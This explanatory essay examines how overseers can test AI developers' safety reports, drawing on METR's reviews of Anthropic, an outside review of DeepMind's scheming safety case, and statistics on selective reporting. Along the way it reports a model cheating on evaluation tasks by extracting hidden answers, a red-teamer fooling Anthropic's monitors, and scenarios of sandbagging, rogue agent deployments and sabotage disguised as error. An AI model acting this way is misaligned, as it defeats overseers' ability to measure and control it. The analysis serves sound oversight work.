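METR also thought the survey's wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do. The title referred to "ASL 4", a level at which Anthropic expects to need stronger safeguards, and the first line said the survey was a main input to ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR was also sceptical that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because of its own controlled trials on AI and programmers' productivity.

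The survey question allowed for only "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it summarized the survey in its report. A reader would have thought that staff had ruled out more than they were asked about.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, so automated AI research could serve as an early warning. METR considered this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. METR was therefore "uncertain" whether the absence of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

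METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. From the report alone, it would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science in months of public use. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

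#### Two versions of the review

METR published its review in two versions. The original, which METR (2026) recommends to readers, covers the report as Anthropic wrote it and criticises the miscounted answer. The updated version takes account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, so it reports no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. Someone who reads only that version could easily miss the counting error, which appears in a footnote and an appendix. The updated version is the better guide to how dangerous the model is, but an overseer who wants to know how accurately a developer reports before anyone checks should read the original.

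### Agreement that came from outside the report

METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence about the reports than it may seem. In the May review, METR explained that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and classed some issues as critical if the answers had not satisfied it. METR therefore found no critical issues partly because of what happened after Anthropic released the model.

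A regulator that must approve a model before release has no record of its public use. It would have had only Anthropic's report, and METR said it would probably disagree in that position. The regulator also can't use METR's eventual agreement to justify approving the next model on a similar survey. If that model turned out to be dangerous, people would get hurt during months of public use like those that reassured METR.

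Public use is also better evidence for some claims than for others. If Opus 4.6 could replace researchers, many users would have had reason to discover this and say so, so their silence is good evidence that it can't. Sabotage is harder to notice, and Anthropic's definition includes actions that only contribute to a catastrophe much later. Suppose two months without a major incident are 98% probable if a model is harmless and 90% probable if it is capable of rare, hidden sabotage. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so an overseer who began at even odds would become only 52% confident that the model is harmless. METR's reliance on public use was therefore more convincing in May, when the claim was about research ability, than in March.

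Outside evidence also takes time to arrive. METR began its third review in March 2026 and published it in May. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the review did not apply to it.

### What three reviews of one company can show

Most of the factual errors that METR found made Anthropic's models look safer than the evidence justified. Anthropic understated the pressure on the chain of thought, counted a missing answer as a no and left out the word "modest". The flawed sabotage experiments are the exception. Four cases are too few to estimate how often developers make such errors, and METR was looking for overconfidence, so it was more likely to notice reassuring errors than alarming ones.

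The reviews can't establish whether any of the errors was deliberate. Anthropic handed over the evidence that exposed them, which a company intent on deception would be unlikely to do. Motivated reasoning fits the survey better than deception does. Someone who expects the model to fall short would naturally ask the five people who disagreed to explain their answers, and see no need to question the other eleven.

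Anthropic also chose to be reviewed. Another company that expected criticism could have decided not to invite METR, so reports that nobody outside has checked may contain worse errors. METR learned about the missing answer only because Anthropic described its follow-up conversations, and this openness makes Anthropic look worse than a secretive rival. An overseer who ranked developers by the number of published criticisms would therefore favor those that give outside reviewers no access.

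The stakes were also fairly low. Bowman and colleagues described the pilot as practice for possible future obligations, and METR agreed in each case that the models posed very little risk. So the reviews don't show how Anthropic would report on a model if an accurate risk rating would force it to delay the model's release. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the two reviews from 2026.

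METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside AI companies start operating without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for this pilot assessment. METR wrote the assessment itself, so it provides evidence about the risk but not about how accurately the four companies describe it. The next section includes a review of a Google DeepMind safety case.

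### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's second company-wide report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers events up to mid-July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, can demand an outside review of these reports, but The Next Web and thezvi noted that it had not done so for this one. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that Anthropic's alignment tests become less reliable if the company trains its models with those tests in mind. That objection was useful, but an overseer can't treat Claude as an independent judge of whether Claude models are safe.

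The risk ratings had become less favourable since February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, says that two of the four risks moved up, though neither went above "low". These were misalignment and help with known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had discovered the eleven-month gap in its filters. The blogger writes that automated research "stays" at low, but Anthropic had rated that risk very low in February, so a rating of low would be a third increase.

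Anthropic still had no replacement for the research tests that had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The company wrote of a newer system, which it calls Model 2, that "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. One test, which measures how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, still separates the models. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on it, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

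Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 outside the company. That protects the public from misuse, but outsiders will not get the months of experience with the model that persuaded METR about Opus 4.6. An overseer would have to rely on Anthropic's own tests, its account of how staff use the model, and whatever access it gives to assessors.

Anthropic had also changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. In saying so, it comes close to conceding that they would have met the old one. Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, and thezvi thinks AI replacing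 experts is a reasonable main scenario, though he worries about leaving out other routes. An overseer should still ask whether the models meet each threshold, because otherwise a new definition could hide an increase in risk.

The argument about misalignment depends heavily on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Much of the evidence for the first claim is that models did badly in tests of reasoning or acting without leaving traces. As thezvi points out, a model that did have covert capabilities might also recognise the tests. METR had raised the same problem in both of its sabotage reviews. Another of METR's concerns reappears in the August report, which discloses that training had exposed the models' chain of thought to grading, in thezvi's words,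 "quite a lot".

Anthropic's claims together imply that the risk from misalignment is "very low", but it rated the risk "low" to allow for its own uncertainty. Even thezvi, who rejects several of the claims, agrees with that rating. As with METR's reviews, a critic's agreement with the rating does not imply agreement with the argument.

Anthropic also argues that its monitoring would probably reveal seriously misaligned behaviour. In reply, thezvi points to the three security incidents from Anthropic's test runs, which the company discovered only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. METR had already tested Anthropic's monitors. According to its June progress report (METR, 2026), a METR researcher with access to internal systems spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current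 models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. That reasoning holds only if a model has to write down its plans, which METR had questioned in October 2025.

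## How can a reader test the argument without relying on its author?

METR used private documents and its own tests of the models to judge Anthropic's reports. A reader who has neither can still examine the reasoning. This can show that a conclusion would not follow even if every reported result were accurate, though it won't uncover a test result that the developer has hidden.

### The steps of a review

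Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, mostly from public documents. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, recommends a process for other reviewers. The table condenses that process to six steps and adds the slant that each step counters.

| Step | What the reader does | Slant it counters |
|---|---|---|
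| Fix the decision and the claim | Write down what the case is meant to justify, for which system, and what counts as harm | Narrow scope and vague wording |
| Work out the dangers independently | List the ways the system could cause that harm, and guess the weakest points, before reading the developer's list | Tests chosen where the model does well, and the reader's tendency to adopt the author's assumptions |
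| Check each inference | Ask whether the sub-claims could all be true and the main claim false | Motivated reasoning, which lets welcome steps pass unexamined |
| List defeaters | Attach every specific doubt to the part of the argument it affects | The author's confirmation bias |
| Build counter-cases | Combine the most serious doubts into an argument that the case does not justify its conclusion | The reader's confirmation bias when faced with a well-organised case |
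| Judge the remaining doubt | Decide whether each unanswered doubt could change the decision | Standards that drift towards approval |

The second step works best before the reader sees the developer's list of dangers, because it is hard to think of others afterward. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each reviewer also work alone before the team meets, so that the first person to speak doesn't set everyone's view.

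### Setting out to show that the system is unsafe

To counter confirmation bias, Leveson proposed that reviewers try to show that the system is not safe, an approach Barrett and colleagues adopted. Reviewers learn more from searching hard for a route to disaster and failing to find one than from looking for signs of safety, because almost any system has a few.

Other safety engineers have asked for the same thing. In the mailing-list thread where Leveson summarised her objections, Matthew Squair called for "pitiless non-advocate reviews" and said he would trust a safety case more if it argued that the system was unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) asks the people writing a safety case to examine why the system may be unsafe. It also warns against writing the case after the system is finished, because by then there is more pressure to show that the system is safe and less chance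 to change the design.

Eliminative argumentation, a method developed by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, makes a procedure out of this attitude. The author states a claim, lists the reasons to doubt it, and becomes more confident as each doubt is removed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes the method's three kinds of defeater, which fit the fictional chatbot easily:

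- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a trial in which novices did better with the chatbot than without it.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a test that gave the model only one attempt at each problem.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning, such as the ready-made component that lets a novice skip the difficult step.

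The third kind is the easiest to miss, because the claim and the evidence may both be correct.

*Assurance 2.0*, the framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that Barrett and colleagues used, also relies on a systematic search for defeaters. Its arguments should preferably be deductive, so that the sub-claims together guarantee the claim above them. If a step isn't deductive, the author has to add the missing assumption as a claim, which a reader can then challenge. The aim is what *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls indefeasibility, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The framework also includes counter-cases, in which the reviewer organises objections into an argument with claims and evidence, which is harder than writing critical comments in the margin.

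### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind researchers published the safety case in May 2025. It is an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way when used inside the company:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
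2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developers run and monitor it, and its ability to use that knowledge.

Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for setting out the argument in its safety case unusually clearly, admitting some of the case's weaknesses, and making the tests public. But at their first step, they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they came up with 14 possible purposes. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. In the main diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe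 harm even if misaligned, but in the text it mostly discussed harm through scheming.

DeepMind did not define severe harm either, so Barrett and colleagues set the threshold at a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people, or injures thousands.

Barrett and colleagues then worked out how Gemini could cause such harm. In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service. The change passes the automated checks and a colleague approves it, but under normal traffic it brings down Google Cloud for airlines, hospitals and payment companies. The agent needs to be able to write code, but it doesn't need stealth or situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues considered this scenario moderately plausible without further safeguards. However, they had read DeepMind's paper before developing their scenarios, so they did not fully follow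 their own advice to think before reading. Their list may therefore be skewed towards scenarios that contradict DeepMind's theory.

### Does severe harm need both stealth and situational awareness?

The conclusion does follow from the two premises. If severe harm requires two abilities, DeepMind only has to show that one is missing. This makes the first premise very valuable to it. Suppose an overseer is 80% confident that Gemini lacks the stealth and 80% confident that it lacks the awareness, and treats the two as independent. The chance that at least one is missing is:

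1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%

But if either ability were enough to cause severe harm, both would have to be missing:

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

Both calculations use the same test results and differ only in their theory of what harm requires. The two sets of tests are probably not independent, because a model could deliberately do badly on both, which would pull the first figure down towards 80%. Barrett and colleagues recommend that DeepMind argue that its model lacks both abilities.

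#### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind supported the stealth requirement by comparing the model with the company's employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to cause such harm. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, but Barrett and colleagues found no threat modelling or examples in the paper, only a short paragraph making the comparison.

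Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and chose two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Barrett and colleagues argue that neither disaster required anything like top human-level covert behaviour, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls.

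The Knight Capital loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so that example fails by their own standard. The CrowdStrike loss was well above the threshold, and one example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The premise about human employees is therefore false as DeepMind worded it.

That does not yet refute the claim about a scheming model. CrowdStrike's engineers had nothing to hide, so their accident doesn't directly show how much stealth a saboteur would need. DeepMind could also reply that its paper covers scheming, not accidents. This reply defends the paper's text but not the broader claim in the diagram.

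Still, the accident shows a weakness that a saboteur could use. A model with the same access could submit a harmful change on purpose and, if asked, call it a mistake. It could also search for a flaw that the checks would miss, whereas CrowdStrike's flaw got past them by chance. If a single change is enough, the model may need no stealth beyond behaving normally until then. A plan with many suspicious steps would be much harder to hide, and the accident provides little evidence about such plans. So the example seriously weakens DeepMind's theory only for sabotage in one step.

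Barrett and colleagues mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that one of its traders had concealed. The trader acted deliberately and under ordinary oversight, and the loss exceeded the threshold. Because DeepMind did not define "top human-level", it might answer that the trader's stealth must have been exceptional. But if everyone who gets away with serious sabotage counts as exceptional, the theory is true by definition and no evidence could refute it.

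#### The situational awareness requirement

The two accidents have no bearing on whether a scheming model needs situational awareness. DeepMind claimed that experts agree it does, and cited two sources. According to Barrett and colleagues, these sources support the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but not that "basic" awareness is the right minimum. One of the sources also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

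The requirement is plausible for scheming, since it is hard to deceive an overseer without knowing that there is one. But a model that scores badly on a test of whether it can discover its circumstances may still be told them in its instructions when it is deployed. It might also find login details left within reach. An overseer should therefore ask what information is available to the whole system, including through its instructions, memory and tools. Barrett and colleagues modelled such a system as 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself.

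### What the test results support

DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In nine of the awareness tests, the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues count about three distinct tests among the 11. A model could also fail for reasons other than poor situational awareness, such as a lack of persistence or skill with tools.

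Barrett and colleagues found two of the stealth tests informative. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other to get forbidden content past an automated filter. Gemini's poor results on both are evidence that it lacked stealth. A third test measured whether a model could steer people towards a bad decision, and current models did so without detection 35% to 56% of the time. Barrett and colleagues attribute this largely to persuasion, so it is little evidence about stealth, but it is a reason for concern about human oversight.

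The likelihood ratio of the results for each claim was judged in words instead of numbers. The results gave moderate support to the narrow claims that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support to the broad claims that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use, which are the kind of claim the safety case needs.

The two team members who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them look at each result from several angles, but the team reports that the outputs were "not directly useful". The probabilities were too subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. Bloomfield was on the team and co-wrote the work this weighing is based on, so he had no obvious reason to play down its value.

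### Three counter-cases

The team wrote three counter-cases to argue that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion in the form stated. The team does not claim in any of them that Gemini will cause severe harm.

The first is that the tests cannot show that the abilities are absent. A model might underperform deliberately, a possibility DeepMind acknowledges but does not rule out. The tests also cover a narrow range and observe only what the model does, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but does not act on it. Barrett and colleagues add that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a system from the outside. That last point applies to every safety case built on such tests, whether or not the model is safe. It is a good reason to ask for other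 kinds of evidence, but an overseer can't use it to judge Gemini in particular.

In the second counter-case, the team challenges DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work or who could stop it. Models can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies may share the same fault. People grow tired of false alarms and come to trust a tool that usually works. If models also write the code that monitors later models, the oversight is no longer independent of models. This counter-case is the most damaging of the three because the stealth requirement depends on oversight that works at least as well on models as on employees.

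The third is that regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear power never rely on product testing alone. They also want evidence about how the company operates, including whether it controls changes to the product, protects its tests from tampering, gives someone the power to veto a release, and has competent safety staff. That is a fair demand if DeepMind used the case to approve a deployment, but if the paper was research, the team is judging it against a purpose DeepMind never intended.

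### What the review cost and what it added

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. That is much less work than developing a frontier model, but the review was slow. It appeared 11 months after the safety case, and DeepMind expected its argument to hold for immediate successors within about four months.

Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt DeepMind's safety case. Ten are new, and they point out that DeepMind had already named the other ten without resolving them. DeepMind said its case would hold for the near future despite these ten, but it did not estimate the risk they posed or explain why that risk was acceptable.

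After a first reading, the team already agreed that the case was incomplete, and between them the members had noted many of the problems that the structured review later developed. The team says that if DeepMind had been working closely with them, they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing material before reviewing it further. A regulator with the power to return an incomplete application could do the same.

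### An assessment the outsider builds

A safety argument can fail even when the system is safe, so an overseer who wants to know the risk itself needs someone to assess it directly. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck classes the DeepMind review as the work of a reviewer and METR's Frontier Risk Report as the work of a producer, which makes its own assessment.

For that report, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. It asked whether they had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly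 have started a small rogue deployment but not made it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down.

METR had to decide how much to trust the companies' answers, even though it did not have to accept or reject a developer's argument. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used its own evidence as well as the companies' accounts of how they used their agents. It judged what the agents could do by combining those accounts with six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and public information. If a company had understated its model's abilities, the tests might have contradicted it.

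Claims about training are harder to check. METR thought that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. METR also tested how well models performed without written reasoning and how misleading the reasoning could be. These experiments help show whether monitoring works, but they don't establish what happened during training. The word "intentionally" also means that the companies' statements don't rule out accidents, such as the training pressure on written reasoning that Anthropic had first described to METR as negligible.

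In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on private evidence. A reader of the Frontier Risk Report has less information. The companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR noted this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public knowing. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR acknowledges that METR depends on good relations with them. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

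Barrett and colleagues depended much less on the developer than METR did. Anyone can check their objections against DeepMind's paper, whereas a reader of METR's report has to trust METR about facts it cannot publish. However, Barrett and colleagues could not answer how much danger the models posed, as METR did in its report.

Both kinds of assessor have to decide what to conclude when a developer withholds information. Buck points out that if they make their best guess, a developer that is doing surprisingly badly benefits from keeping quiet. If they assume the worst, the developer can tell its staff that the outsiders have no idea what is going on. Buck recalls that some people at Google DeepMind found the website AI Lab Watch less credible after it gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little. An assessor can avoid much of this problem by judging separately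 how large the risk probably is and whether the developer has shown it to be acceptable. METR did this in May 2026, when it agreed with Anthropic's rating but found the evidence inadequate.

### Objections to structured review

A determined critic can always think of another doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes the rule that *Assurance 2.0* has for this. The author either refutes each doubt, called a "defeater", or accepts it as a residual doubt, starting with the most significant. A doubt that could not change the decision therefore need not delay it. Someone still has to judge which doubts are significant, however, and developers and critics will often disagree.

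Critics can also mislead themselves by raising so many objections that one is likely to seem strong by chance. The first counter-case against DeepMind has six parts, and Barrett and colleagues treat any one of them as enough if it is strong. Suppose each kind of objection has a 20% chance of seeming strong even when the safety case is sound. If the six are independent, the chance that at least one seems strong is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. A developer that repeats a test until it gets a good score benefits from the same effect. *CoDefeater* (2024) explores using language models to find defeaters, which could save reviewers time but may worsen the problem by giving them many more weak objections to sort through.

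A list of defeaters counts against a safety case only if a sound case would have attracted fewer or less serious ones. An overseer should therefore pay most attention to objections that name a specific claim and say what evidence would answer them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how a case should gain claims and evidence as its authors deal with defeaters, so an objection that no evidence could answer doesn't help them improve it. An overseer also shouldn't penalise a developer for listing its own doubts. By listing its own, DeepMind made half of the reviewers' list easy to write, and a less candid company would have looked better on a simple count of defeaters.

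Outsiders may also misunderstand what they are reading. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft, but Barrett and colleagues had little other contact with the company. They judged the paper as support for a deployment decision without knowing whether it had that role, so some of their criticism may be unfair. But if a developer does rely on a safety case to deploy a model, the developer has to say which model, where and for what purpose, and a misunderstanding by careful readers is a sign that it has not. Reviewers can address this by asking the developer those questions in the first week.

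The most serious objection is that hardly anyone has tested whether structured review leads to better decisions. Habli and colleagues report that people question whether safety case work is worth its considerable cost, but add that the same could be asked of every safety activity. The mailing-list thread with Leveson lists experiments that somebody ought to run, including tests of which errors reviewers are good at spotting and whether an explicit safety argument helps or hinders them in finding weaknesses.

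The DeepMind review does not fill this gap. It had no comparison group, Barrett and colleagues report no decision that changed because of it, and one of the people judging the method had helped invent it. The early success of the first reading could mean that the later steps added little, but the team had studied the method the week before, so the method may have helped them from the start. A fairer test would give several teams a safety case with known flaws, have only half the teams use the method, and compare the flaws each group found and how many false alarms it raised.

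Barrett and colleagues noticed that the members with more experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering found more problems on the first reading. An overseer with little time should probably put experienced people on the first reading before committing to all six steps.

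## How far should a reader discount the reported results?

Even a well-argued safety case can rest on results that the developer picked. Those results deserve less weight than they seem to, and a reader can sometimes work out how much less. The likelihood ratio has to use the probability that the developer would obtain the result and report it, not just obtain it.

### One pass out of how many tries?

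Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe model passes it 10% of the time. If the developer ran the test once, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. An overseer who started at even odds becomes 90% confident that the model is safe.

Now suppose the developer ran the test five times and would report any pass it got. It has nothing to report only if all five tries fail, so the chance of a reported pass is:

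safe model: 1 − 0.1⁵ ≈ 99.999%

unsafe model: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.99999 / 0.40951, or about 2.4, so a prior probability of 50% rises only to 71%. With more tries, a pass soon provides almost no evidence.

| Tries, if the developer reports any pass | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 71% |
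| 10 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 53% |

Usually the overseer doesn't know how many tries there were. If one and five seem equally likely, the overseer should average the chances of a reported pass:

safe model: (90% + 99.999%) / 2 ≈ 95%

unsafe model: (10% + 41%) / 2 ≈ 25.5%

The ratio is about 3.7, which gives 79% confidence. The lower of the two ratios should get more weight because about 80% of the passes that unsafe models produce come from the developers that had five tries. A simple average of the two ratios would be 5.7, which is too high.

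The corrected likelihood ratio of 2.4 is the best a reader can do without knowing whether the four results the developer left out were passes or fails. If the overseer saw all five results and they were one pass and four fails, the ratio would be 1 to 729, which is very strong evidence that the model is unsafe.

### When the tries are not independent

The calculation treats the five tries as independent, but they probably share the same problems, prompts and grader. In the extreme case, every try gives the same result as the first, so a reported pass is worth 9 again, however many times the developer ran the test. Assuming independence therefore overstates how much picking the best result weakens the evidence.

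It also exaggerates the value of honest repetition. Suppose the developer reports all five tries and all five are passes. If they are independent, the likelihood ratio is 9⁵, or 59,049. If they always agree, it is still 9. An overseer who sees only a 10% chance that they always agree should calculate:

safe model: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 62%

unsafe model: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 1%

The ratio is about 62. A small doubt about independence has removed almost all the apparent strength of the evidence.

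Longer runs of successful tests can even reduce confidence, as Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They study software that must be extremely reliable, such as a nuclear reactor's protection system. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to be sure that it fails at most once in 10,000. Successful tests raise the assessor's confidence at first, but confidence eventually falls if the assessor has any suspicion that the results are positively correlated.

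A long test record with no failures can be a reason to doubt the test, because even very good software should fail now and then. Software that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about a 0.005% chance of getting through a million tests without a failure. If the tests are too easy, or the grader can't recognise a failure, a perfect record is what one would expect, so after a million successes a bad test is the better explanation. Salako and Zhao find that in some situations a few failures would justify more confidence than none.

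An overseer who reads that a safeguard blocked every one of thousands of attacks should ask whether the grader has ever recorded a successful attack. If it hasn't, the developer could plant a few known failures and check whether the grader finds them.

### Runs left out of the count

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard 300 times and reports no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero, and the usual way to bound it is to find the rate at which 300 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

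(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 1%

A developer might report no failures in 300 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%, and add in a footnote that it excluded ten more runs as invalid. If all ten were failures, the result is ten failures in 310 runs, and the upper bound rises to about 5.4%. At that failure rate, 310 runs would produce ten or fewer failures only 5% of the time.

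| Excluded runs that were really failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.4% |

The ten excluded runs are only 3% of the total, but if all ten were failures, the bound would be more than five times higher. The developer would then need about 1,700 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1%.

Which bound to use depends on why the developer excluded the ten failures. If a server crashed before the safeguard had produced any output, the exclusions are unrelated to the result and the bound of 1% stands. If someone looked at the failures and then found reasons to call them invalid, the overseer should use 5.4% until the developer justifies each exclusion.

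### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the result of METR's evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how disputed runs were treated. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, with length given as the time a skilled human would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

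METR published the estimate under three ways of scoring the cheating attempts it had detected:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and none of the rules for scoring the attempts is clearly right. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. Counting an attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success can overstate it, because a model that steals an answer may or may not have been able to find it without cheating.

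A developer arguing that its model lacks a dangerous ability would prefer the 11.3-hour figure. METR could defend that figure because it came from METR's standard method, but METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions.

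If METR had published only the first row, a reader could not have worked out the other two. Applying a general discount to 11.3 hours would not have produced a range of 11 to 270 hours.

### Estimating how often bad results go missing

Statisticians have developed more formal corrections, mostly for medicine and engineering. The most direct extension of the five-tries calculation is a selection model, in which the reader estimates how likely each kind of result is to be published and reweights the published results accordingly.

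Suppose a developer keeps rerunning the test from the first example, publishes every pass, and publishes one fail in ten. The chance that a published result is a pass is then:

safe model: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 99%

unsafe model: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 53%

A published pass is only weak evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 1.9. But a published fail is stronger evidence of danger than usual, with a ratio of 43 instead of 9, because a developer with a safe model would nearly always have had a pass to publish.

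The hard part is finding out how selectively the developer publishes, for example that it publishes only one fail in ten. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows how to estimate this selectivity from repeat experiments. Suppose outsiders repeat a large number of published tests under the same conditions. Without selection, a published pass followed by a fail on the repeat should be about as common as a published fail followed by a pass. If there are 80 pairs of the first kind and ten of the second, a pass was eight times as likely as a fail to be published.

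When Andrews and Kasy applied this to experiments in economics and psychology, they estimated that statistically significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Their second method, which needs no repeats, compares precise studies with imprecise ones, assuming that both would show the same spread of true effects if results weren't selected for publication. Applied to research on minimum wages, it suggested that studies finding a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as those finding no significant effect. For studies of mass deworming, they could not rule out that there was no selection. So a reader shouldn't assume that every set of published results is slanted, or that those that are slanted are all slanted in the same way.

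In its basic form, the correction assumes that whether a result appears may depend on the result but not separately on the truth behind it. It also assumes that outsiders report every repeat and that they repeat the same test, which in AI they often don't. If outsiders give an AI model better tools than the developer did, many reassuring results will turn into alarming ones even if the developer published everything. The correction can handle a developer that runs many analyses and reports only the good ones, but it needs an extension to handle one that distorts a single analysis. It also yields only relative chances, so an overseer could learn that passes are eight times as likely as fails to appear without learning how many fails are missing.

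All this requires many comparable tests, which a psychology journal has. An overseer of one AI model may have only five or ten results, several from tests that nobody outside the developer has repeated.

### Asking experts how large the bias is

Where there is too little data, a reader can ask experts to estimate the bias. Rebecca Turner, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) set out a procedure in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*. The assessors write down the exact question they want answered and describe an ideal version of each study. They list how the real study fell short of the ideal one, and how even the ideal study would have answered a different question. For each bias, every assessor marks a range that they judge twice as likely to contain the true size as not. The expected bias shifts the result, and the uncertainty about it widens the margin of error.

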